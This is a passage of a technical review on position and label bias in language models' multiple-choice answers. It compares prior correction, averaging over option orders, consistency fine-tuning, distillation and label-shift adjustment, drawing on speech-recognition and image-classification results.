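Dividing by a constant prior can't change the answer if the evaluator then averages log probabilities over a full set of rotations, because the averaging cancels any constant label preference. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) points out that the cancellation isn't exact if the evaluator averages the probabilities themselves, and real preferences may depend on more than position. For instance, rotation keeps most neighbouring options together, so it may not cancel a preference that depends on which options are adjacent. In Ok and colleagues' tests, about one in ten questions with stable answers under the rotations had answers that changed under another balanced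 set of four orders.

Full rotation takes many queries when the list of options is long. Liu and colleagues describe a method that first has the model score each option separately, so that order doesn't matter, and then rotates only a shortlist. With 60 options and a shortlist of five, rotation takes five queries instead of 60.

### Stable but wrong answers

The reversal product increased the share of questions with a stable wrong answer by 6.2 points, more than twice its gain in accuracy. Order averaging can make a wrong answer stable whenever the model slightly prefers that answer's content.

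In the radiator question, a model might assign content probabilities of 0.45 to "light", 0.40 to "heat" (the correct answer), 0.10 to "solar" and 0.05 to "electrical", then double the weight of whichever option is at A. "Heat" wins when it is at A, by 0.80 to 0.45, and "light" wins in the other three rotations. Averaging over the rotations removes the advantage of A, so the model answers "light" every time. Its answer no longer depends on the order of the options, but its accuracy on this question falls from 25% to zero.

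About 39% of the questions that stopped flipping under the reversal product settled on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, it was the option the model had already chosen most often across the different orders, as in the example. The model had already answered 38% of these questions wrongly in every rotation, moving only between wrong options, so its accuracy on them did not fall.

Averaging over a fixed set of orders brings the flip rate to zero by construction, however accurate the model is. Agreement between separate, uncorrected answers is better evidence of accuracy, but doesn't guarantee it. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested two versions of Jev, another decision model, on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The two versions gave the same answer in every order tested on 88.3% and 86.0% of the questions, and 8.7% and 8.1% of those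 answers were wrong.

*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) found more errors among stable answers on WMDP-Cyber, a test of knowledge that could help with cyberattacks. 21.3% of stable answers were wrong, compared with 62.5% of unstable ones. Part of that difference follows from the definitions, because a model can be consistently right in only one way but wrong in several.

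A flip is still a useful warning that the model's answer may be wrong. In the *Maya a1* experiment, the original model averaged 41.6% accuracy on the 245 questions that flipped and 78.6% on the rest. But testing two random orders found only 77% of the unstable questions with three options and 48% of those with twelve. Testing four orders found 82% of the twelve-option ones.

### Averaging for evaluation, fine-tuning for single queries

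For evaluations that need strict consistency, Guda and colleagues recommend averaging over option orders at inference, with a cache to reduce computation. For a service that can make only one query per question, they recommend fine-tuning the model to be less sensitive to order.

Averaging raised accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gains were on QASC, a set of school science questions with eight options, where Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 48.9% to 83.7%. The exception was Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy fell from 55.2% to 45.5%.

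The fine-tuning trains a rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the model. To change a matrix of 3,000 by 3,000 weights, for example, it adds the product of one column and one row, which takes 6,000 trainable numbers instead of nine million. A user can detach the adapter for other tasks, so this kind of training is reversible. It also doesn't need the correct answers. Its loss for each question is

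loss = Σ (log p − log p̄)² + λH

Here p is an option's probability in one order, p̄ is its average over the orders, and the sum covers every option and order. The first part penalises variation between orders. A model could make it zero by giving all the options equal probabilities, so the second part penalises entropy, H, which is highest when the probabilities are equal. The researchers set the second part's weight, λ, to 0.1.

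The next table works this out for a hypothetical question with two options, X and Y, where X is correct.

| Probability of X in the two orders | Variation | Weighted entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Training pushes the model away from the inconsistent answers in the top row, and the entropy penalty favors confident answers over uncertain ones. But a model that is confidently wrong has the same loss as one that is confidently right, so this method can also produce stable wrong answers.

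The paper's headline averages favour PriDe on accuracy and the adapter on consistency. They don't match the appendix, which lists the results for three models on four datasets. Averaging the relative changes in those 12 results gives much smaller benefits:

| Average relative change | Adapter, headline | Adapter, appendix | PriDe, headline | PriDe, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +20% | +7% | +42% | +4% |
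| RStd | −8% | +19% | −24% | +6% |
| Variation between orders | −59% | −45% | +188% | +302% |

On all four datasets, PriDe lowered Phi-2's accuracy, by at most 1.9 points, and raised its RStd. PriDe's average gain in accuracy comes from one result, Llama-3.2-3B on QASC, where accuracy rose from 48.9% to 87.2%. Without that result, PriDe's average change in accuracy is −2.5%, and the adapter's is −0.7%.

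The paper contains two sets of results for the fine-tuned Phi-2, which explains part of the mismatch. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge is 55.9% in one set and 75.5% in the other. With the higher set, the adapter's average accuracy gain is 20.5%, close to the headline figure. PriDe's headline figure may also come from different Phi-2 results, but the paper doesn't include any that would produce it. The comparison is therefore a poor basis for choosing between the two methods.

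The appendix contains a good reason to try training and prior correction together. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, the adapter cut the variation in Qwen2.5-3B's probabilities between option orders by 37%, but it made accuracy less even across the letters, raising RStd from 1.8 to 7.7 points. Prior correction might have corrected this new imbalance, but the researchers didn't apply it to the fine-tuned models.

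### Moving the adapter to other questions

Guda and colleagues also trained adapters on one dataset and tested them on the others. They conclude that the adapters generally transfer well, and their summary shows less variation between option orders in every case, but the detailed results on QASC are far more mixed.

| Model | Adapter trained on | QASC accuracy without adapter | QASC accuracy with adapter | Answers that change when the order is reversed, without and with adapter |
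|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Medical questions | 89.5% | 85.9% | 21% → 18% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ARC-Challenge | 89.5% | 30.1% | 21% → 83% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ARC-Challenge | 48.9% | 24.0% | 65% → 89% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Telecommunications questions | 48.9% | 13.7% | 65% → 99% |
| Phi-2 | ARC-Challenge | 15.8% | 92.7% | 97% → 11% |

The Llama adapter trained on telecommunications questions reduced the variation in probabilities by 74%, yet reversing the options changed almost every answer. Both can happen if the probabilities become nearly equal, because tiny differences then determine the answer. The entropy penalty is meant to prevent this, but it apparently failed here on unfamiliar questions.

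The summary lists an average accuracy gain of 28% for the same adapter on other datasets, but the detailed results show a loss of 32%. Some of the detailed results are also doubtful, because the Llama adapters trained on ARC-Challenge and on QASC have identical accuracies on both of the other datasets, probably due to a copying error. Anyone reusing such an adapter should test its accuracy on the new questions, since variation can fall even when accuracy collapses.

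### Shuffling in training and voting at inference

An earlier project from the same group combined shuffled training with order averaging. *QMOS* (Guda, Ashungafac and colleagues, 2024) describes an entry in a competition to answer questions about telecommunications standards with Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. The group gave the model relevant passages from technical documents and fine-tuned it on 1,461 questions. At inference, the model answered each of the 2,000 test questions under 20 random option orders, and its most common answer was used.

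| Version of Phi-2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| With retrieved passages | 66.39% |
| Fine-tuned as well | 76.90% |
| With voting over 20 orders | 81.65% |
| With voting and shuffled training | 84.65% |

The paper reports that voting improved on the fine-tuned model's 76.90% by over 6%, and that shuffling in both stages improved on it by about 10%. These are relative gains, equal to 4.75 and 7.75 percentage points. Shuffled training therefore added three points, or 60 questions, to the gain from voting. The researchers didn't report results for shuffled training without voting, so shuffled training alone might have reached a similar score with one query per question instead of 20.

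Voting should become less useful as training makes a model less sensitive to answer order. Lin (2026) used this as a test in *PACT*. Lin fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 as a decision model, with a penalty for giving different probabilities when the answers' letters changed, plus three other new penalties. A control model was trained with the same settings but without the penalties. Lin trained each version three times and tested it on 324 questions.

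| | Flip rate | Accuracy with one order | Accuracy averaged over four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 12.1% | 82.2% | 84.6% |
| With the four penalties | 9.8% | 84.6% | 83.8% |

Averaging raised the control's accuracy by 2.4 points but did not improve the penalised model's. The control with averaging was exactly as accurate as the penalised model without it, which suggests that the two stages partly substitute for each other. Training with the penalties took 1.37 hours instead of 0.50, but averaging requires four queries for every later answer.

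But the differences amount to only a few questions, and another training recipe without the penalties gained just 0.5 points from averaging. The consistency penalty may also have contributed little. In single runs, removing it raised the flip rate from 8.0% to 9.3%, whereas removing a penalty related to missing evidence raised the rate to 17.6%.

### Distilling the averaged answers

A developer can also use order averaging to produce training data. In distillation, a small model called the student learns to reproduce the output of a larger one, the teacher. Liusie and colleagues had the teacher answer each training question with the options in every order, averaged its probabilities, and trained a student to predict the average from a single order. The extra queries are then needed only to produce the training data. The method needs no answer key, and it can work with a teacher that returns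 only text. In one test, the student reached its best performance with 32 sampled answers per training question.

Training a small student model on a larger teacher's averaged predictions worked well for a simple task, choosing the more coherent of two summaries. The teacher, FlanT5 with 11 billion parameters, was right 61.6% of the time with the summaries in a single order and 68.9% after averaging over both orders. The student, with 330 million parameters, reached 65.1%, and its sensitivity to order was 0.04, compared with the teacher's 0.42.

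On RACE++, the students were too weak to answer the questions alone. The best reached 47.9%, and the others scored about 27%, barely better than guessing. The researchers therefore trained another kind of student, which also sees one answer from the teacher and learns to correct it. This student reached 68.1%, almost equal to the teacher's 68.3% when averaged over 24 orders of the answer options, and used only one query to the teacher and one to the small student. It was still somewhat sensitive to order (0.25, compared with the teacher's 0.67), and it needed about 30,000 training questions, compared with about 2,000 for the summary task.

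The student models were trained and tested on the same kinds of question, so these results don't show how well the method transfers to other kinds. The students are also trained to match the teacher's average over different option orders, so they learn any wrong answer the teacher gives consistently across those orders.

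## When a preference for one label is a useful heuristic

A preference for one label can be evidence about which answer is correct when the options come from a ranked list, because the first candidate is right more often than the others. Most of the methods described so far treat such a preference as an error. The weight it deserves depends on how often each label is correct where people will use the model.

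### Bayes' theorem and changed label frequencies

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a rule for adjusting predicted probabilities when categories are more or less common in practice than in the training data. The paper starts from medical studies that recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, learns from such a study and gives a new patient a 70% chance of having the disease, or odds of 7 to 3. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has the disease, healthy patients are nine times as common as sick ones, so the odds fall to 7 to 27 and the chance to about 21%.

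The correction follows from Bayes' theorem. If y is the correct category and x is the evidence about a case, then

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y)

The first factor on the right is how probable the evidence would be if y were correct, and the second is how common y is. Sick people have the same symptoms in the study and the clinic, so only the second factor changes. We can correct the classifier by dividing its probability for each category by that category's frequency in training and multiplying by that category's frequency in use. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) uses the term "label shift" for this situation, in which p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same.

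In a multiple-choice question, y is the correct label and x is the question with its options in the listed order. PriDe's content probability takes the place of p(x | y), and the model's output is that probability multiplied by its label prior. The rule therefore becomes:

probability that a label is correct ∝ model's output × expected frequency of the label ÷ estimated prior of the label

The evaluator should replace the model's prior over labels with the frequency at which each label is expected to be correct. If the correct answers are spread evenly, this amounts to dividing out the whole prior, as PriDe does. If the model's prior already equals the expected frequencies, the output needs no correction.

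Saerens and colleagues divide by the label frequencies in the training data because they assume the classifier has learned them accurately. A fine-tuned language model may have learned a much stronger preference than its training labels justify, so the version above divides by the model's measured prior.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) applies the same rule to medical predictions but writes it in log odds, where the correction is a subtraction and an addition. An error in the model's log odds therefore stays the same size after the correction. If the estimated prior overstates the odds of A by a factor of two, A will need twice the odds to be chosen on every question.

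Saerens and colleagues tested their correction on three sets of medical records. They trained small neural networks on equal numbers of cases from two categories, then tested them on data where one category made up 20% of cases. Correcting for the true frequencies raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. The breast cancer classifier improved less because it was already accurate and had fewer close decisions for the correction to change.

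### The rule applied to the WSJ transcripts

The next table shows a hypothetical blank from WSJ, the business-news collection in the speech-recognition experiment. The model's outputs are invented, but Hu and colleagues measured the priors and training shares.

| Label | Model's output | Estimated prior | Share of training labels | After dividing out the prior | After replacing the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
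| A | 0.900 | 95.68% | 75.51% | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.080 | 2.92% | 10.27% | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.63% | 6.84% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.006 | 0.42% | 4.16% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| E | 0.004 | 0.35% | 3.22% | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Dividing out the model's whole prior selects B, while replacing that prior with the training frequencies selects A. The model's output favours A over B by 11.25 to 1, but its usual preference for A is 32.8 to 1, so the content of this blank favours B by about 2.9 to 1. A is correct 7.4 times as often as B in the training data, so including the training frequencies puts A ahead by about 2.5 to 1.

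A therefore needs output odds of 32.8 to 1 to beat B under full removal, but only 4.5 to 1 under replacement. The two rules disagree only when the odds fall between those figures, where replacement chooses A and full removal chooses B.

Partial corrections fall between the two rules. The system in the *AnyJev Technical Report* divides by the prior raised to the power 0.75, which its developers chose by comparing results on 230 combinations of model and question with known answers. This is the same as removing the whole prior and then multiplying by its fourth root. With the WSJ prior, that would mean assuming A is 2.4 times as likely as B, and A would need output odds of 13.7 to 1 to be chosen. Matching the 7.4 to 1 in the training labels would take a power of about 0.43. The report warns that its correction lowers accuracy when some labels are correct far more often than others, which follows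 from the rule.

### What the WSJ calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the training frequencies hold at test time. In this example they can shift somewhat, because A remains the better choice as long as it is correct at least 2.9 times as often as B. A different speech recogniser or a new kind of recording could change the ratio.

It also applies one average frequency to every blank. A recogniser assigns each candidate transcript a probability, and when its top two are almost tied, the first is unlikely to be right seven times as often as the second. An evaluator with access to those probabilities could use them to set an expected frequency for each blank. The 7.4 to 1 figure is the best guess only for someone who knows nothing about a candidate except its rank.

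The third assumption is that p(x | y) stays the same, so that blanks where B is correct look the same in training and in use. This could fail even if the frequencies didn't change. For example, a better recogniser might put B ahead of A only when the two sound nearly identical, and the audio would then be weaker evidence of which is right.

Finally, the model's probabilities must be accurate apart from the label preference. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* gets its best results by first adjusting a classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right. Fine-tuned models are often overconfident, which could explain part, but not all, of the gap between a prior of 33 to 1 and training labels of 7 to 1. If the model only exaggerated all its log odds by the same factor, its top choice would stay the same, and dividing out the prior should have lowered accuracy on a test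 with the training frequencies, such as WSJ, but accuracy there rose.

### The same preference in an exam

In an exam with randomly placed answers, no label deserves extra weight. A model that always answers A scores 25% on four-option questions, the same as one that picks at random. If a model can do better than chance, favouring A lowers its score.

The next table compares two models on invented two-option questions. One follows the content, and the other gives A three times as much weight as B. The content points to the correct option either 60% or 90% of the time, and both models are given that percentage.

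| How often the content points to the correct option | How often A is correct | Accuracy when following the content | Accuracy when favouring A by 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% (exam) | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% (ranked list) | 60% | 75% |
| 90% | 50% (exam) | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 75% (ranked list) | 90% | 90% |

With weak evidence, the content favours one option by only 1.5 to 1, so the second model always answers A. This lowers its score by ten points in the exam and raises it by fifteen in the ranked list. The exam score also doesn't show how well the second model can judge the options, because it would score 50% even without reading them. With strong evidence, the content favours one option by 9 to 1, and the preference doesn't change the model's answers.

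A preference for one label doesn't help on real exams either. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* reports four extra runs of a teaching exam, with every correct answer moved to A in the first run, B in the second, C in the third and D in the fourth. Some models did worse when the answers were at D. But the correct answers in the original exam were spread almost evenly across the labels, so the models made up for their losses on D questions with gains on the others, and their ordinary scores were very close to their averages over the four runs.

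The choice of measure can also favour full removal. *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets* (2020) points out that a measure which averages over categories treats them as equally common, whatever their real frequencies. If A is correct on 75.5% of WSJ blanks, a model that always answers A has an accuracy of 75.5%, but its average recall is 20%, because its recall is 100% for A and zero for the other four labels. Dividing out the whole prior therefore suits an evaluator who wants high average recall, while replacing it with the real label frequencies suits one who wants the most correct words. RStd, the spread of recall across labels, also assumes that answers are placed randomly, as Ok and colleagues note. On a ranked list, a model that makes the best use of the ranking will have uneven recall.

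### Estimating the expected frequencies

An evaluator often doesn't know how frequently each label will be correct. A sample of questions with known answers gives an estimate, but Saerens and colleagues show how to get one without any answers. Their method starts with the training frequencies and uses them to correct the classifier's probabilities on the new data. It then takes the average corrected probability of each category as its new estimated frequency, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

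On artificial data with two categories, the method took at most five rounds. When the true share of one category was 10%, it estimated 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. Correcting with the true share would have given 94.0%. When the frequencies hadn't changed, the correction lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 86.9%. Saerens and colleagues therefore recommend first running a statistical test for whether the frequencies have changed.

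They also worried that the procedure might stop at a set of frequencies that was better than nearby ones but not the best overall. The 2019 paper on label shift proved that this can't happen, because the quantity the procedure maximises has no separate peaks.

If a language model has an exaggerated preference for A and the evaluator starts with the WSJ training frequencies, the excess A answers will make the procedure overestimate how often A is correct in the new data. Starting with the prior measured by rotating the options avoids this error if that prior is accurate.

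Prior matching, as used in *Investigating the Emergent Audio Classification Ability of ASR Foundation Models* (2023), gives each label a weight and adjusts the weights until the average corrected probabilities equal the expected frequencies. It requires no rotations. The researchers assumed even frequencies throughout, but the method accepts any others, so on WSJ an evaluator could set the target for A at 75.5%. If that target is wrong, the method will still adjust the average probabilities to match it.

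### Whether models lean on position when unsure

Hu and colleagues argue that the preference for A gave their model a safe choice when it was uncertain. This combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that models rely on position when uncertain, that doing so makes them more accurate, and that it limits the damage when they are wrong.

Good evidence supports a weak version of the first. The flip-rate results and the Maya experiment showed that flips are concentrated in close or low-confidence answers. Ok and colleagues also found that these answers lean towards the model's preferred letters as strongly on ten-option questions as on four-option ones.

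A model can choose its preferred label mainly on hard questions without having a special strategy for them. A model that always triples the weight of A will still choose B when the content favours B by 9 to 1, but will switch to A when the content favours B by only 2 to 1. This constant preference looks like a fallback because it changes the answer only on close questions. A true fallback would grow stronger as the model became less certain. The difference affects the choice of correction, since dividing the label probabilities by a single prior can remove a constant preference but not one that varies with uncertainty.

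Comparisons between models are less direct. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved every correct MMLU answer to the same letter and repeated the test for each of the four letters. The next table shows the accuracy gap, in points, between the best and worst letters. The models ran with extended reasoning mode off, and "step by step" means the prompt asked them to reason briefly before answering.

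| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, five worked examples | Step by step | Step by step, five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Reasoning narrowed the gap for most models, which fits the idea that they rely less on position once they have worked out an answer. Model size predicted the gap less well. When answering without reasoning, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 had nearly twice the gap of the 8-billion-parameter version.

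The gaps were often larger in languages other than English. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B's gap was 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2's was 3.6 in English and 20.8 in Chinese. DeepSeek-V4's was at most 3.4 in all five languages tested. The models may have been less certain in the languages where their gaps were larger, but the researchers didn't measure the models' confidence on individual questions.

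The worked examples had a large effect on the smallest model, whose accuracy fell by 56.9 points when the correct answers moved from A to B. Li and colleagues suggest that the correct labels in such examples may be unevenly distributed. If so, the model may have used them as evidence of which label is usually right. That would be sensible if the examples resembled the test, but here they didn't.

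### A test with one hundred options

Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, looked for fallback more directly. They gave models a numbered list of 4 to 100 Korean sentences and asked for the only one with a spelling or spacing error. They tested each of 30 incorrect sentences 1,000 times at every list length, with a new selection of correct sentences in a new random order each time.

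They ran an easier version, in which the correct sentences were simple, and a harder one that also included complex sentences. They measured the lean towards early options by subtracting the share of correct answers in the first ten positions from the share of the model's answers there. A model that favours no position should score close to zero.

| Model | Harder version: accuracy with 4 options | Harder version: accuracy with 100 options | Harder version: early lean with 100 options | Easier version: accuracy with 100 options | Easier version: early lean with 100 options |
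|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% | 1.6 points | 99.0% | 0.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 2.5 | 98.1% | 0.2 |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 1.5 | 95.1% | −0.1 |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 52.6 | 80.0% | 9.1 |
| EXAONE-4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 31.2 | 71.4% | 1.9 |

HyperCLOVAX-Think and EXAONE-4.0, two Korean models, heavily favoured the first options when the test became hard. The two Gemini models also made more errors, but their errors were spread over the list. A.X-4.0, another Korean model, got almost half of the hardest questions wrong, but it slightly favoured later options and was more accurate when the incorrect sentence came late in the list.

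Difficulty alone therefore doesn't make a model fall back on the first options. EXAONE-4.0 got more than a quarter of the easier questions wrong but showed hardly any preference for the first options. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed about as little preference on the harder questions, where its accuracy was similar to EXAONE-4.0's on the easier ones.

The long prompt wasn't the main cause either. When Lee and Son added thousands of tokens of irrelevant text to the shorter lists, most models still performed well. HyperCLOVAX-Think was an exception: adding an English passage about astronomy to the easier 100-option version lowered its accuracy from 80.0% to 64.9% and raised its lean toward early options from 9.1 to 17.7 points.

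It is harder to establish whether the two models favour early options because they are unsure. Their preference was much stronger in the harder version, as we would expect if they used position as a fallback. But when Lee and Son split the harder lists into two groups by difficulty, both models favoured early options in both groups, which Lee and Son describe as a persistent strategy. The grouping used average accuracy across all the models, so it may not reflect how certain each model was. The test also covers only one task and 30 incorrect sentences.

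### Whether the lean raises accuracy

In Lee and Son's test, defaulting to the first options couldn't help, because the order was random. Picking the first sentence without reading the list is right about 1% of the time, the same as picking any other sentence. A model that does this loses accuracy on questions it could partly answer from the content.

In a ranked list, a preference for one label can help, but only up to a certain strength. On WSJ, Hu and colleagues compared the model's preference of 33 to 1 with no preference. Removing the preference raised accuracy, so 33 to 1 was too strong, but a weaker preference might work better than none. Bayes' theorem gives a preference of about 7 to 1, which they didn't test.

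They could test it on their existing outputs by multiplying the corrected probabilities by the training frequencies. If the assumptions hold, accuracy should rise above the 92.6% that full removal reached. The gain might be small, since few blanks may have output odds in the range where the two rules give different answers.

### Whether the fallback limits the damage

Choosing A is a safe default because it can't make the transcript worse than the recogniser's own, whereas a wrong B or C can, but A may still be the wrong answer.

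Suppose A is correct on 40 of 100 difficult blanks, B on 45, and another option on 15. Each wrong choice results in one wrong word, and the model can't tell the blanks apart.

| Choice for all 100 blanks | Correct | Recogniser's errors fixed | New errors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 45 | 45 | 40 |

Choosing B leaves five fewer errors, so it gives the lower word error rate. Choosing A makes sense only if a new error is worse than an old one, for instance because people have already checked parts of the transcript. If a new error counts twice as much, B is worth choosing only if it is more than twice as likely as A. Word error rate, the measure that Hu and colleagues report, counts both kinds of error equally, so the safety of A does not lower it.

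On an exam, a wrong A is as bad as a wrong D, so no label is a safe default the way the recogniser's transcript is.

A different worst case arises when the label frequencies are unknown. Saerens and colleagues mention an older approach, the min-max criterion, which uses the decision rule for the least favourable frequencies. If the content is equally informative whichever label is correct, the least favourable frequencies are equal, and the rule is to divide out the whole prior. In the two-option example with weak evidence, the model that follows the content scores 60% however often A is correct. The model that favours A scores 75% if A is correct three quarters of the time, but 25% if A is correct one quarter of the time.

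## Why late removal may work better

A preference that makes a model's answers worse may still have helped it learn. Hu and colleagues suggest this is why dividing out the preference for A at inference led to fewer word errors than shuffling the options in training. At least three other explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

### Four explanations and their predictions

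The options are originally listed in the recogniser's ranking order, and shuffling destroys that information. Prior correction removes only the model's average preference for label A. If the model has learned to rely on the recogniser's top candidate more in some recordings than in others, it will still do so after the correction. If this explanation is right, late removal should have no advantage on exam questions, where the order is arbitrary. Shuffled training should also do as well as late removal on speech if each option's rank is written beside it.

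Hu and colleagues' explanation is that a safe default makes the task easier. This could work through the fine-tuning loss, which pushes up the score of each training question's correct label in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that label. Suppose a model has learned only how often each label is correct on WSJ, the business-news collection. A blank whose answer is A then gives a push of 0.24, and a blank whose answer is B gives 0.90. Only 24% of the blanks have an answer other than A, but they supply 55% of the total push. With shuffled options, the same model would give every label a probability of 0.2, so every blank would give an equal push and these blanks would supply only 24% of the total.

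Training in the original order may therefore concentrate on the cases where the recogniser's top candidate is wrong. Any label that was correct as often as A would have the same effect. If this explanation is right, the model trained in the original order should judge content better than the shuffled model. Researchers could check this by comparing the two models' accuracy under order averaging.

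Another possibility is that fine-tuning exaggerates how often A is correct and prior correction undoes the excess. If so, correction should raise accuracy most where the estimated prior is furthest above the true label frequency. This could explain why correction works better than leaving the model alone, but not why it works better than shuffling, since training on shuffled options shouldn't produce the excess.

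Finally, the model may have preferred some labels before fine-tuning began. Training on shuffled options doesn't teach a new preference, but a short run may not fully remove the old one, and some preference did remain in the *Maya a1* experiment. Prior correction divides out any preference it measures, regardless of origin. If this explanation is right, the shuffled model still had an uneven prior, and dividing it out would have closed the gap.

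### Excess preference and accuracy on nine speech collections

Hu and colleagues' published figures allow a rough test of the exaggeration explanation. In the next table, the excess is the estimated prior for A minus A's share of the training labels. The last column shows how much lower the word error rate was with prior correction than with shuffled training.

| Collection | Excess preference for A (points) | Accuracy gain from correction (points) | Lead over shuffled training (points) |
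|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 24.3 | 15.0 | 0.1 |
| TED-LIUM3 | 22.9 | 15.3 | 0.6 |
| WSJ | 20.2 | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| SwitchBoard | 18.8 | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| LRS2 | 18.6 | 7.8 | 0.5 |
| CommonVoice | 15.6 | 8.9 | 0.5 |
| CHiME-4 | 6.6 | 13.1 | 0.4 |
| CORAAL | 5.5 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| ATIS | 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.4 |

Excess and gain are only weakly correlated across the nine points (0.45), and chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong more than a fifth of the time. The paper does not report this relationship, which is inferred here from its data. LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM3 have the largest excess and the largest gains, and ATIS has the smallest of both. The correlation rises to 0.69 without CHiME-4 but disappears (−0.14) if LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM3 are left out instead.

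CHiME-4 is a serious exception. Its estimated prior favours A over B by 9.2 to 1, and the ratio in its training labels is 8.8 to 1, so there was almost no excess to remove. Bayes' theorem implies that dividing out this preference should lower accuracy if A is correct as often in the test as in training, but accuracy rose by 13.1 points. It also rose on CORAAL and ATIS, which also had little excess. One possible reason is that A was correct less often in the test questions than in the training questions.

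Correction's lead over shuffled training has no clear relation to the excess (correlation −0.12). LibriSpeech has the largest excess and the smallest lead. This is weak evidence too, because the leads are small and the published error rates are rounded to a tenth of a point, but it fits the argument that exaggeration can't explain why correction beat shuffling.

Image recognition provides better evidence that networks exaggerate label frequencies. In *Prior2Posterior*, Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) trained networks on photographs in which some categories were far more common than others. They estimated each network's prior by averaging its output probabilities over the training images. For the common categories, this prior was higher than their actual share of the images.

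They then compared two late corrections on an image set with 100 categories, the largest of which had 200 times as many images as the smallest. Dividing by the actual frequencies raised accuracy on a balanced test from 43.4% to 48.7%, and dividing by the measured prior raised it to 49.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from removing the ordinary imbalance, and about one point from removing the exaggeration. Bhat and colleagues suggest that overfitting causes the exaggeration. Overfitting usually lessens as training data grow, so it doesn't easily explain why, in the speech results, the collections with the most training data had the strongest priors.

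### Rebalancing late when categories are uneven

Researchers face a similar choice when some image categories have many more training examples than others. They can balance the training data from the start, or train on the data as they are and adjust the network later. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compared these approaches on ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 categories with between 5 and 1,280 training images each. The test images were spread evenly over the categories.

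A network of this kind turns an image into a list of features, and its final layer turns those features into a score for each category. Kang and colleagues could therefore rebalance the final layer without changing the features.

| Training method | Accuracy, all categories | Accuracy, categories with fewer than 20 images |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | 44.4% | 7.7% |
| Balanced from the start | 45.1% | 15.5% |
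| Gradual change from natural to balanced | 47.2% | 19.4% |
| Natural, then whole network retrained on balanced data | 46.3% | 24.5% |
| Natural, then only the final layer retrained on balanced data | 49.5% | 27.0% |

Training on the natural frequencies produced the best features, and rebalancing worked best when it left those features unchanged. It required no additional training examples. Rescaling the final layer's weights, with a strength chosen by testing, reached 49.4% accuracy.

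This supports late removal less strongly than it seems to, because balancing images differs from shuffling answer options. To balance ImageNet-LT, the researchers had to show the network the same five images of a rare category repeatedly, which probably teaches it poor features. Shuffling doesn't repeat or drop any questions. The network must also learn what a rare category looks like from a few examples, and *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that it may generalise poorly to new images of that category as a result. Shuffled training avoids this problem because the label E has no content of its own to learn.

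*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of removing the same preference. The late version subtracts the logarithm of each category's training frequency from its score after training. The early version adds that logarithm to the score when calculating the training loss and leaves it out at inference. Both versions train the network on the same images at the same frequencies, so this is a cleaner comparison of the two stages.

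For a simple model whose loss has a single lowest point, both versions should give the same predictions. With neural networks, the two can reach different solutions, so Menon and colleagues measured the results. The table gives the error rate averaged over categories, so rare and common categories count equally.

| Dataset | No adjustment | Late adjustment | Adjustment in the training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
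| CIFAR-10-LT | 27.2% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 61.6% | 58.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet-LT | 53.1% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| iNaturalist | 38.7% | 34.0% | 33.6% |

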